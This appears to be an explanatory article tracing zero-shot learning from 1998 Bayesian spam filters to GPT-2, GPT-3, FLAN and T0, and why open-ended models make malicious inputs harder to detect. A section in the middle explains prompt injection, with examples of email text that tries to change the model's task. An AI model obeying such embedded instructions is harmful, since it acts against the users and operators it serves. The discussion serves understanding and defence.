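# Zero-shot behaviour of large language models and the difficulty of detecting malicious inputs

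## Before 2019: one model for one task

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. People type requests in ordinary language, and the same model can translate a letter, summarise a contract or write a computer program, though nobody trained it separately for each task. When it does a task from the instruction alone, without worked examples, researchers call the behaviour zero-shot. A malicious input is a request, or text planted in a document the model will read, that is meant to make the model cause harm or act against the wishes of the people who run or use it. Operators try to catch such inputs before the model acts on them. This is hard partly because a system that accepts any request has no list of normal requests to compare a new one with.

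Before 2019, the usual way to get a computer to do a language task was to collect examples of that task, have people label them, and train a model on the result. *Incidental Supervision* (2020) describes this as the standard method and argues that it cannot scale, since there will never be enough labelled data for all the models people need. Each model did only one task, which made the method expensive but also made the models, such as spam filters, fairly easy to defend.

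### A filter for junk mail

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, described one of the first junk-mail filters to learn from examples in 1998. They started with 1,789 real messages, 1,578 labelled as junk and 211 as legitimate. They trained the filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on the other 251. In this approach, called task-specific supervised training, a model learns from labelled examples of the one task it will perform and chooses between answers the designer fixed in advance, in this case junk and legitimate.

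The program first reduces each message to a checklist of 500 features, mostly words, that best distinguish junk from legitimate mail. From the training mail, it counts how often each feature appears in each kind of message. For a new message, it multiplies these frequencies together and factors in the overall share of junk to calculate the probability that the message is junk. The multiplication assumes that words occur independently. This assumption is false, which is why the method is called a "naive" Bayesian classifier, but it works well enough. Sahami and colleagues had the filter label a message junk only if the probability was above 99.9%. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk in the test, and 97.1% of the messages it labelled junk were junk. When they added some 35 hand-picked phrases and 20 other clues, such as the sender's type of address, these figures rose to 98.3% and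 100%.

All of this assumes that new mail resembles the old mail from which the counts were taken. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues built that resemblance into their experiment. They mixed 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages that the first author had received, split them into ten parts, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Sahami and colleagues had used a slightly stricter test, in which all the test messages had arrived after the training messages, as they would in real use.

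Real mail changes more than that. Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002) describes a filter built around one programmer's own mail. Graham warned that filtering today's spam proves little because "spam evolves". For example, senders misspell words that would identify their mail as spam. Graham proposed continually retraining the filter on each user's latest mail, after which the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original word.

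### The vocabulary of detection

A detector is a classifier that labels an input as malicious or benign before another system, or a person, acts on it. The spam filter is a detector if we treat spam as malicious input. A detector's errors are either false positives, which are benign inputs labelled malicious, or missed attacks, which are malicious inputs labelled benign. In the most successful run that Androutsopoulos and colleagues report, with a probability threshold of 50%, the percentages work out to 398 spam messages caught and 83 missed. Two of the 2,412 legitimate messages were false positives.

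Whether two blocked legitimate messages matter depends on what the filter does with them. If it deletes them, the user may lose a job offer and never find out, whereas a missed spam message causes only a second's irritation. Androutsopoulos and colleagues treated blocking a legitimate message as λ times as bad as missing a spam message, which implies that the filter should block a message only when the probability of spam exceeds λ/(1 + λ). For a filter that deletes messages, they followed Sahami and colleagues and set λ to 999, which gives the 99.9% threshold. With 200 word features and no further processing of the text, the filter caught about 355 of the 481 spam messages and blocked about two legitimate ones. By this measure, it was more than four times worse than no filter. One setting, with 300 features and every word reduced to its base form, blocked no legitimate messages and caught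 about 63% of the spam. The researchers doubted that anyone could reliably find that setting in practice, and concluded that a filter that deletes mail was not safe enough to use.

Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* gives a similar explanation for why so few people had taken up the idea. The better of the two filters researchers presented in 1998 caught 92% of spam, but with 1.16% false positives.

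The base rate is the share of all inputs that are malicious, and a detector's apparent quality depends heavily on it. In the linguistics experiment it was 16.6%. The filter with 398 catches and two false positives had one false alarm in every 200 alarms. If it received a million messages, of which only one in a thousand was spam, and its two error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 828 of the 1,000 spam messages. It would also block about 828 of the 999,000 legitimate ones, so half of its alarms would be false. (Two errors are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, but the share of false alarms would rise with any plausible figure.) Sahami and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. On their first collection, which was 88% junk, the full filter raised no false alarms. On a second, which was about 20% junk, 7.7% of its alarms were false, and it caught only 80%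 of the junk. The second collection was also a different body of mail, a user's entire intake for a year, so the base rate may not explain the whole difference.

The last term is the out-of-distribution input, one that comes from a different source or is of a different kind from the training data. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, repeated their work on one person's real correspondence and left out messages that were not in English. For a filter trained on that collection, a message in Greek is out-of-distribution. The filter does not flag such a message. Its probabilities for spam and legitimate always add up to one, so it classifies the message as one or the other, and handling it differently requires a separate check.

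### What narrowness gives a defender

Such a check is easy to justify for a system with one job. The designer of a mail filter has thousands of examples of normal mail, and a single user's normal mail is even easier to recognize. In Graham's mailbox, the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost as a password because it appeared in many legitimate messages and in no spam. Spam used a small vocabulary of sales talk. On that one mailbox, the filter missed fewer than five spam messages in a thousand and, by Graham's count, blocked no legitimate mail.

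A message is spam because it is sent blindly to thousands of people, and the same text sent to one friend would be fine. One could therefore object to filtering messages by their words. Androutsopoulos and colleagues raise this objection and answer that spam happens to form a distinct genre, on topics that legitimate mail rarely mentions, so its language indicates how it was sent. This method fails when a spammer happens to write like the recipient's friends. Graham gives the example of an advertisement that got through his filter because it was full of the names of programming languages and also contained the name of a friend. Almost anyone else's filter would probably have caught it.

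A defender who knows the task can even write down the signs of an attack by hand. Microsoft Outlook 2000 came with 58 such patterns for spam. On the personal mail collection, they caught 53% of the spam, and about one in twenty of the messages they flagged was legitimate. Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that the trained filter performed far better.

The fixed set of answers also limits what an attacker can do. A spammer who defeats the filter only gets a message into an inbox. No wording can make the filter forward the user's correspondence or send mail, because it can only output two labels. The designer can therefore work out the worst result of a wrong answer before the system runs.

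A spam filter can reduce the harm of false positives by returning doubtful messages instead of deleting them. A note asks the sender to post the message again to a private address, perhaps with the answer to a riddle such as the capital of France. This takes a person a minute, but answering thousands of riddles is impractical for a bulk mailer. Androutsopoulos and colleagues counted a false positive under this arrangement as equal to nine missed spam messages instead of 999, and using the filter was then better than having none at every setting they tried on the linguistics mail. They also let known senders skip the filter, so only people the user did not yet know well would get the riddle. To imitate this in their personal collection, they kept only the first five messages from each correspondent, which cut the number of legitimate messages from 1,182 to 618.

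Strangeness was not necessarily good evidence of spam. By trial and error, Graham chose a spam probability of 0.4 for words that were new to the filter, slightly on the innocent side, because spam words "tend to be all too familiar". Graham also didn't want to treat unknown addresses more harshly, because old friends change theirs. Designers could reject an odd message because a mistake did little harm. Later work on unfamiliar inputs gives more reasons to distinguish oddness from malice.

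### Zero-shot learning in its first sense

A model with a fixed set of answers cannot identify anything outside that set. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling pointed out in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (2009) that there are tens of thousands of kinds of object, and that suitable training images exist for very few of them. Zero-shot learning began as a way round this problem, using a description to recognise a class that had no examples in the training data. *Hierarchical Prototype Learning for Zero-Shot Recognition* (2019) gives the usual example that someone who knows what a horse is and what stripes look like can recognise a zebra at first sight if told that it looks like a horse with stripes.

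The idea had several names at first. Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008), in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, tried it on recognising written characters and on a ranking problem from drug discovery. A year later, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues introduced the current name in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* and explained the mechanism. Their method describes each class by its answers to a list of questions. For animals, the questions might be whether the animal is furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, eats meat and moves slowly, so a dog is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. A model learns to predict these answers from the raw input, using the classes that have examples. For a new input, the method predicts the answers and picks the class with the nearest description. That class need not have appeared in training, as long as someone has entered its description.

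Their own test used brain scans of nine people, recorded while they thought about 60 everyday things, such as a bear or a truck. The researchers trained the model on 58 of the words and had it match scans of the remaining two to the right words, repeating this for every possible pair. The quality of the word descriptions seemed to matter a good deal. With descriptions made from people's answers to 218 questions, the model was right 80.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. With descriptions drawn from statistics of how words occur together in text, it was right 69.7% of the time.

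The first use for text dates from 2008. Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, noted that ordinary classifiers treat category names as arbitrary tags, although a person can sort posts into "baseball" and "politics" without training because the names mean something. Their program represented each document and category name by the Wikipedia articles most strongly associated with its words, then put the document in the closer category. On ten two-way sorting tasks made from newsgroup posts, it was right 85.29% of the time with no labelled examples, while a conventional classifier scored 71.71% with ten labelled examples and 92.41% with a hundred. The researchers had expanded some of the category names, for instance changing "mac" to "macintosh apple". Song and Roth (2014), in *On Dataless Hierarchical Text Classification*, later reported that a refined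 version could compete with training on thousands of labelled examples. With this method, a mail program could fill a folder called "invoices" without the user first filing any invoices by hand.

Most early systems had to choose only among new classes, and the input was guaranteed to belong to one of them. Mixing new classes with familiar ones brought back the problem of the Greek message. *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer* (Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues, 2013) dealt with it by first testing whether an image was an outlier relative to the training classes, then passing it to one of two models, one for familiar classes and one for unseen classes. The survey *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) also puts a novelty check before classification when both kinds of input can occur. A positive result from the check meant only that the object was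 probably of a new kind, and nobody took it as a sign of bad intent.

The older meaning was still current in April 2019, when Facebook's *What is zero shot learning* explained the term using a system that recognises a flamingo without having been trained on a picture of one. In work on language models, beginning with GPT-2 and GPT-3, the term came to mean performing a task from an instruction alone. Both senses involve working without training examples, but they differ in who decides what the system does. A zero-shot classifier of the older kind only sorts inputs, and its designer or operator supplies the possible answers beforehand. With a language model, the user supplies the task along with the input, and the answer can be any text.

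## 2019 and 2020: language models perform tasks from a description

In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text on a web page, but it could also answer questions about a story, write a rough summary and translate French poorly. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, explains why they had hoped for something like this.

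### How predicting text can teach a task

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answers. Researchers call this stage of training, which is the first and largest, pre-training.

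One page in GPT-2's training text quotes a Canadian politician in French, then gives the English after the words "which translates as". A model that can translate even a little French assigns higher probabilities to the English words than one that can't, so training favours parameters that make translation possible. In the same way, training favours answering on pages where an answer follows a question, and summarising on pages where a long post ends with a one-line summary. Radford and colleagues called this idea a speculation, and built GPT-2 to test it.

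The model's output must also depend on the task. A junk-mail filter estimates p(output | input), for example the probability of the label "junk" given a message. A general system may have to translate a letter for one user and summarise the same letter for another, so it must estimate p(output | input, task). Designers had often built a separate component for each task. But a person can also describe the task in text, so that a translation example becomes a single sequence: the words "translate to french", the English text, and the French text. Other researchers had already trained one model on ten tasks in this format, using labelled examples of each.

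Radford and colleagues argue that the labels are in principle unnecessary. Training on labelled examples scores the model only on the output part of each sequence, while ordinary language modelling scores it on every token, including those in the output. A model that predicted every token as well as possible would therefore also predict the outputs as well as possible. Real training stops well short of this ideal. In preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with labels.

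This works on real text only if the text contains examples of the tasks. Most earlier language models were trained on one kind of writing, such as news or Wikipedia. The GPT-2 team wanted to collect text without assuming which tasks would come up later. They gathered the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, using the score as a simple sign that somebody had found the page worthwhile. After removing duplicates and all Wikipedia articles, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they named WebText.

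### What GPT-2 could do

The best result came on *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), a reading test with 127,000 questions from 8,000 conversations about short passages. In one passage, Jessica is turning 80 and is expecting her family to visit. The questioner asks whether she planned to have any visitors, then "How many?", then "Who?", which can't be understood without the earlier questions.

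CoQA scores answers by F1, a measure of shared words taken from an earlier reading test, *SQuAD* (2016). Precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), ignoring punctuation and articles. The reference answer to "Who?" is "Annie, Melanie and Josh". A model that answered "Annie and Josh" would have a precision of 1, a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of about 0.86, so leaving out one of the three guests lowers the score by only 14 points out of 100. The measure can also be too harsh. Asked whether a girl liked her new room, one person may say "yes" and another "she loved it", which have no words in common. Reddy and colleagues therefore compared each answer with several human ones, and people scored 88.8 against each other.

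GPT-2 scored 55 without using any of the 127,000 training examples. That matched or beat three of the systems that Reddy and colleagues had trained on those examples, though their best system scored about 12 points higher. By 2019, a newer trained system was close to the human score. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often relied on simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. The prompt also contained the conversation so far, so from the second question on it included examples of short answers.

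To get GPT-2 to summarize a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after it. This is short for "too long; didn't read", and people on the web write it before a summary. On a 100-point measure of overlap with human summaries, GPT-2 scored 21.4 with this cue and 15.0 without it, so a few characters of ordinary text were enough to switch the model to summarizing. The summaries were still poor, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

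GPT-2's ability to translate surprised the team most, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French left, about 500 times less than similar research normally used. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 from French to English and 5 from English to French on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5 from French to English. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, while Radford got 14 right out of the 100 he tried. The prompts for both tasks included worked examples, so these results are not strictly zero-shot. Radford and colleagues thought the model was far from usable in practice.

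### GPT-3 and the three kinds of prompt

A year later OpenAI repeated the experiment with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). The model's training text came mostly from a filtered archive of the web, with books and Wikipedia added.

They also tidied up the vocabulary. People had been using "zero-shot" for any test in which the model's parameters stayed fixed, even if the prompt contained examples. Brown and colleagues separated three cases:

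- Zero-shot: the prompt contains an instruction in ordinary language and no examples.
- One-shot: it contains an instruction and one worked example.
- Few-shot: it contains as many worked examples as fit, usually 10 to 100. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at a time.

All three leave the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, updated them by training the model further on thousands of labelled examples of one task.

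Besides CoQA, they used *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a set of about 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question asks which country the Battle of El Alamein took place in. TriviaQA pairs its questions with documents that contain the answers, but GPT-3 got no documents and had to rely on what it had learned in training. The score is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to an accepted one after punctuation and articles are removed. TriviaQA also accepts the alternative names that Wikipedia lists for the same thing. There is no partial credit, so "Napoleonic" is wrong if the accepted answer is "Napoleonic Wars".

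The table gives GPT-3's 2020 scores on these tests and on two other sets of factual questions. The last column gives the best score at the time from a system trained for the task. The systems trained for the three sets of factual questions could also look up documents.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
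| TriviaQA (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| WebQuestions (% correct) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |

On CoQA, the score without task-specific training rose from 55 to 81.5 in about a year. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 with only an instruction beat the 60.5% scored by the best fine-tuned model that also worked without documents. A bug had left some test material in GPT-3's training text. Brown and colleagues compared scores with and without the overlapping examples and found no sign that the overlap had inflated these results.

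Examples in the prompt helped a lot on some tests and little on others, and they helped partly by showing the format. In one test, the model must give the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2% right zero-shot, partly because nothing in the prompt indicated that the passage should end after one word. With several fill-in-the-blank examples it got 86.4%, but with only one it got 72.5%, lower than with none. In translation from French to English, a single example raised the score from 21.2 BLEU to 33.7. One pair of sentences is too little to learn French from, so the knowledge must have been in the model already, and the example helped it to identify the task.

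GPT-3's performance varied widely between tasks. When it had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance, and rephrasing the task did not help. Most scores rose smoothly with model size, but arithmetic improved abruptly in the largest version. GPT-3 also could not reliably follow whatever instruction a user typed. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) points out that this ability came with instruction tuning.

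### Where the ability comes from

Later researchers tested Radford's speculation more directly. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that any model that predicts varied text well must adapt to what it has just read. Suppose the training text includes books about Harry Potter and books about Willy Wonka. At the first "Mr.", a good predictor has to divide its bets between "Dursley" and "Wonka". After it has seen one of the names, it should bet nearly everything on that one. In general, the best prediction is a weighted average:

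p(next token | text so far) = the sum, over all sources, of p(source | text so far) × p(next token | source, text so far)

All the text in the model's context affects the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. On this account, an instruction is strong evidence about the kind of text that comes next. After "translate to french" and an English sentence, the most likely continuations are those found on pages where a French version follows.

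The average is taken over every source in the training text, so performance on one task depends on all the others. Riechers and colleagues showed this by training small networks on flips of coins with different biases, then giving them flips of a fair coin. The predictions got worse at first, because a few heads or tails in a row looked like evidence of a biased coin, then recovered at a rate that depended on how many other coins had been in training. The proof covers only sources in the training text, and the researchers leave open what happens with other sources.

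The best evidence from real text concerns translation. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, for accidental translations. Only 0.34% of the passages contained any, but these held more than 30 million sentence pairs. The researchers found pairs between English and each of the 44 languages they studied, and concluded that none of these was "truly zero-shot". They then trained smaller models with and without the pairs. Removing the pairs lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's zero-shot scores for translation into English from widely used languages by 7.4 BLEU. With 8 billion parameters, the loss was smaller, around 2 or 3 BLEU in several conditions. The accidental translations therefore helped, but the larger model could evidently get more of the skill from elsewhere.

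The same search showed why wording matters. Researchers usually prompted PaLM to translate into French by writing "French:" before the space for the answer. In the training text, translations were often labelled with the language's own name for itself, such as "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues switched to these labels, the share of zero-shot outputs in the right language rose from 69% to 97%, averaged over all the languages. PaLM could already translate, but the usual label often failed to make it do so.

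Few-shot prompts look less like anything on the web, since people rarely write ten solved exercises in a row. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, suspected that models learn to use such prompts from looser repetition. A medical report may mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and, some lines later, "Infant mortality in 2013", which amounts to two examples of one small pattern. They continued training GPT-2 models on text in which they had replaced the last token of the second phrase in such pairs with a random one. Few-shot accuracy on simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb, fell by 51%, compared with 2% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The method probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because random tokens make a model unlearn a pattern, whereas leaving the passages out would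 only stop it from learning more, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

So the ability is broad because the training text is broad, but it is limited by what that text covers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Inuktitut, an Inuit language. If the training text contains none, the model will translate it badly however the user words the request. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the general point that a new task must have some relation to the tasks in pre-training. The choice of text may also affect how a model generalises. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a single preliminary experiment on one half-trained model with 32 billion parameters. The model kept switching between pattern-matching and real generalisation when its further training text was a random sample,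 but it settled when the text was selected to favour one or the other.

These results don't settle whether a model learns a task from the prompt or only recognises one it has met before. Brown and colleagues thought this varied by task, and that translation must be learned in pre-training. But they also gave GPT-3 an invented verb, "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, and it wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes". The word was new, but the task may not have been, since dictionaries contain many examples of words defined and then used in a sentence.

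### Instructions and data in the same text

With a model like GPT-3, an operator could build a junk-mail filter without collecting any junk mail. The operator would paste in a message, add "Is this message junk or legitimate? Answer:", and compare the probabilities the model gives the two words. Brown and colleagues handled yes-or-no tasks in roughly this way, and gave the options meaningful names such as "True" and "False" so that the model could use what it had learned about those words. They did not test the method on mail, and it might well have done worse than the 1998 filter. But if the operator changed the question, the same model would translate the message or draft a reply.

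The 1998 filter's task was built into the program, so if a spammer wrote "the correct answer is legitimate", the filter would weigh those words like any others. In the GPT-3 version, the model predicts the next word from text that includes both that sentence and the operator's question. Spammers could already mislead a filter with innocent vocabulary, but now they can also try to change the task the operator set.

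This follows from how the model learned. *Context is Environment* (2023) observes that nothing in the training text explicitly separates a question from its context except the order of the words. In the article about the Canadian politician, nobody marked "which translates as" as an instruction. The model learned to pick up tasks from ordinary prose, and this training did not teach it to ignore a task that appears in the wrong place. Even without an attacker, someone who wants a long forum post translated may get a summary instead if the post ends with "TL;DR:".

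An operator can mark where the message starts and stops with quotation marks or a line of text, but these marks are part of the same sequence, and a sender can type them too. Accepting only the words "junk" and "legitimate" as output is safer because it limits the damage, as the old filter did, but it gives up the flexibility that made the model attractive. Brown and colleagues already expected misuse to be hard to foresee, since it often involves using a model in ways its designers never considered. A detector in front of such a model also needs the source of each sentence. "Delete every message from the bank" is a normal request when the user types it, but a possible attack when it appears in an email the user wanted summarised.

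## 2021 and 2022: training models to follow new instructions

A model that has only learned to continue text may continue an instruction as if it were the opening of a story. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked a Google model to translate "The dog runs." into French, and it wrote "The dog runs after the cat". Users of GPT-3 avoided this by making a task look like a piece of web text with the answer missing, such as a test paper with an answer key. This took some skill, but in 2021 two groups showed how to make it largely unnecessary. Each group used instruction tuning, which means training a pre-trained model further on many tasks, each phrased roughly as one would put it to a person. The resulting models could also follow instructions for kinds of task left out of the tuning.

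### How Google trained FLAN

Wei and colleagues started with a 137-billion-parameter model pre-trained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Writing a new collection of tasks would have taken a lot of work, so they reused 62 existing datasets and grouped them into twelve types of task, such as translation, summarization, reading comprehension and sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative).

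Each dataset had ten templates, which are instructions with gaps for the details of each example. A film review labelled "positive" could become a question about whether the review is positive, with the label as the right answer. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review. During training, each example used one of its dataset's templates, chosen at random.

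When a task had a fixed set of answers, the researchers listed them after the question. GPT-3's testers had compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but other ways of saying yes take some probability away from the word "yes". The list gives the model the exact words to use.

The tuning took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and added less than 2% to the number of training steps. Wei and colleagues called the tuned model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net.

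### What counted as an unseen task

One of the twelve clusters is natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another. For example, it might have to decide whether "At my age you will probably have learnt one lesson" implies that the number of lessons you'll learn by your thirties is uncertain. FLAN's collection has seven natural language inference datasets. Some earlier researchers would have called one of these datasets unseen if the model had trained on the other six. The test sentences would be new to that model, but it would already have trained on thousands of examples of the same task.

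Wei and colleagues withheld the whole cluster of related datasets from training when they tested a task. Before testing natural language inference, they removed all seven of its datasets and the paraphrase datasets too, because two sentences that mean the same thing follow from each other. They had to tune a separate copy of the model for each cluster they tested, so "FLAN" is a set of models, each trained on a different selection of datasets.

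This is a stricter test, but it depends on how the tasks are clustered, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective. One of their clusters is "commonsense", and Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that datasets under that name range from grade-school science to do-it-yourself instructions and American customs. They grouped tasks mainly by format instead. The rule also covers only tuning, and the pre-training text may well have contained examples of the withheld tasks.

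### What FLAN gained

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 was larger. For this count, the researchers used the template that scored best on a separate set of labelled examples. A user has no such set, so the average over all templates is a better guide to the results they would get. The table uses that average for FLAN. All the scores are zero-shot.

| Test | GPT-3 | FLAN's base model before tuning | FLAN |
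|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 7.2 | 35.5 |
| OpenBookQA, science questions (% correct) | 57.6 | 41.8 | 77.4 |
| RTE, natural language inference (% correct) | 63.5 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 64.3 | 21.9 | 66.5 |
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 14.6 | 3.2 | 18.6 |
| Winogrande, what a word refers to (% correct) | 70.2 | 68.3 | 67.3 |

The middle column probably understates the base model's performance, because Wei and colleagues tested it with prompts that OpenAI had developed for GPT-3.

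Much of the gain came from making the model's existing knowledge easier to reach, as worked examples had done for GPT-3. With five examples in the prompt, the untuned model scored 34.7 BLEU from French to English, almost as much as FLAN scored with none. On a larger set of TriviaQA questions, the untuned model got 18.4% right with no examples and 55.1% with ten, while FLAN got 55.0% with none. But practice on other tasks also seems to have taught FLAN something that the untuned model could not pick up from examples in the prompt. On ANLI R1, a difficult inference test, the untuned model scored about 39% with or without five examples, while FLAN reached 47.7% with none.

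Wei and colleagues then varied the training to see what mattered. They withheld three clusters and added the other seven to the training one at a time. Average performance on the withheld clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off by the seventh. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved performance by almost 10% on average. Using more templates per dataset made hardly any difference. This surprised the researchers, who had written ten for each dataset to stop the model from depending on particular wordings.

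Training on many tasks was not enough without instructions in ordinary language. One version of the model, trained on bare inputs and outputs such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, averaged 37.3 over four withheld task clusters, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. That comparison is a little unfair, because this version saw its first instruction in the test. But a second version, trained and tested with a short tag naming the task and dataset, still averaged only 47.0.

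Instruction tuning helped less on tasks that already look like ordinary text prediction, such as choosing the best ending for an unfinished passage. On seven tasks that involved commonsense reasoning or working out what a word refers to, FLAN beat the untuned model on only three. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning doesn't help when the instruction is redundant. Sanh and colleagues later found a case where instructions lowered accuracy. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing endings, their tuned model got 33.65% right with instructions in the prompt and 57.93% without them. Removing the instructions made little difference on Winogrande.

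The second was that the effect depended on model size. Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved on tasks withheld from training, but the three smaller ones got worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity, leaving none for following new instructions.

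### T0: a smaller model and more varied prompts

The size result did not hold generally. Sanh and colleagues trained a model called T0 with 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets withheld from training. Tuning also improved a version with 3 billion parameters.

They made their test harder than FLAN's in some ways. They tested a single model on four withheld tasks: natural language inference, sentence completion, working out what a word refers to, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. They chose natural language inference because most people can do it without being taught. For each dataset, they reported the median result over all prompts rather than the result for the best one, reasoning that choosing a prompt using labelled examples is no longer truly zero-shot.

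The prompts came from 36 contributors at 24 institutions, and the organizers encouraged them to be inventive. One contributor asked whether two questions were duplicates by writing as a Quora administrator who wanted to know if they could be merged. Sanh and colleagues thought this variety might explain why their small model improved with tuning when Google's did not. They thought pre-training might also explain it. T0 was built from T5, a model that had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, and other research had found that this kind of pre-training works better. Nobody had varied the two factors separately, so the cause remained unclear.

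Training on more prompts also made T0 less sensitive to wording. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 withheld datasets and narrowed the spread of scores between prompts on 7. Adding datasets also raised the scores but did not reliably narrow the spread. Varied tasks and varied wording therefore seem to help a model in somewhat different ways, and Google's finding that extra templates were nearly useless may apply only to templates that resemble one another.

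### The same request in different words

Instruction tuning is meant to let people ask in their own words, so it matters how much the results depend on wording. Early models were very sensitive to it. Sanh and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-3 for the RTE inference test. GPT-3 got 58.8% right with the prompt OpenAI had published and did about as well as guessing with the other nine. FLAN was better but still uneven. On CB, an inference test of only 56 examples, it averaged 64.1% across its templates and scored 83.9% with the best one.

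In 2023 Sun, Shaib and Wallace measured this more systematically in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*. They collected 319 instructions from 36 graduate students in language technology, who wrote what they would use themselves for tasks in two large test collections. They then compared these with instructions used in the models' training. Across five models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters, overall accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower when the wording was new. The size of the drop varied widely. When the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca had to sort texts into several categories, its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. On multiple-choice exam questions, the accuracy of most models hardly changed, probably because there are few ways to ask for a choice of A, B, C or D.

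One result suggests that the models relied on recognising familiar instructions as well as on understanding their meaning. Sun and colleagues gave the largest Flan-T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters, either correct instructions it had not seen in training or familiar ones from a completely different task with the same form of answer. On average over seven datasets, the model was more accurate with the wrong but familiar instructions. The test considered only the listed answers, so the model could often work out the task from the question, and a familiar format may have helped it more than an accurate description. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the instruction.

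Making the models bigger did not close the gap in this study, at least between 80 million and 11 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues thought much larger models might do better, but *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews evidence against relying on that. In one study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-70B-chat's scores with the best and worst prompts differed by more than 45 points, and the variation was slightly greater than for the 7-billion-parameter version.

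Sadrieh's own experiments show why a user can't solve the problem by finding one good wording. In tests on four models, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example. A wording that produces the right answer to one question may produce the wrong answer to another, and few wordings were best or worst throughout. The obvious remedy is to train on several paraphrases at once, but for 57% of the trained parameters, at least two paraphrases pushed the value in opposite directions. A method that resolved these conflicts nearly halved the variation in models in which all parameters were trained, with little loss of accuracy.

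Other work from 2026 found much less sensitivity:

- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had a model rewrite dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Over 262 rewritten prompts, there was no statistically reliable change in the choices of four models.
- *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared models with people on survey questions. In one test people agreed with themselves across paraphrases about 85% of the time, one model about 90%, and eight other models every time.
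- *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose instructions include rules for using tools. Rewording the rules changed its accuracy by at most 1.95 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down.

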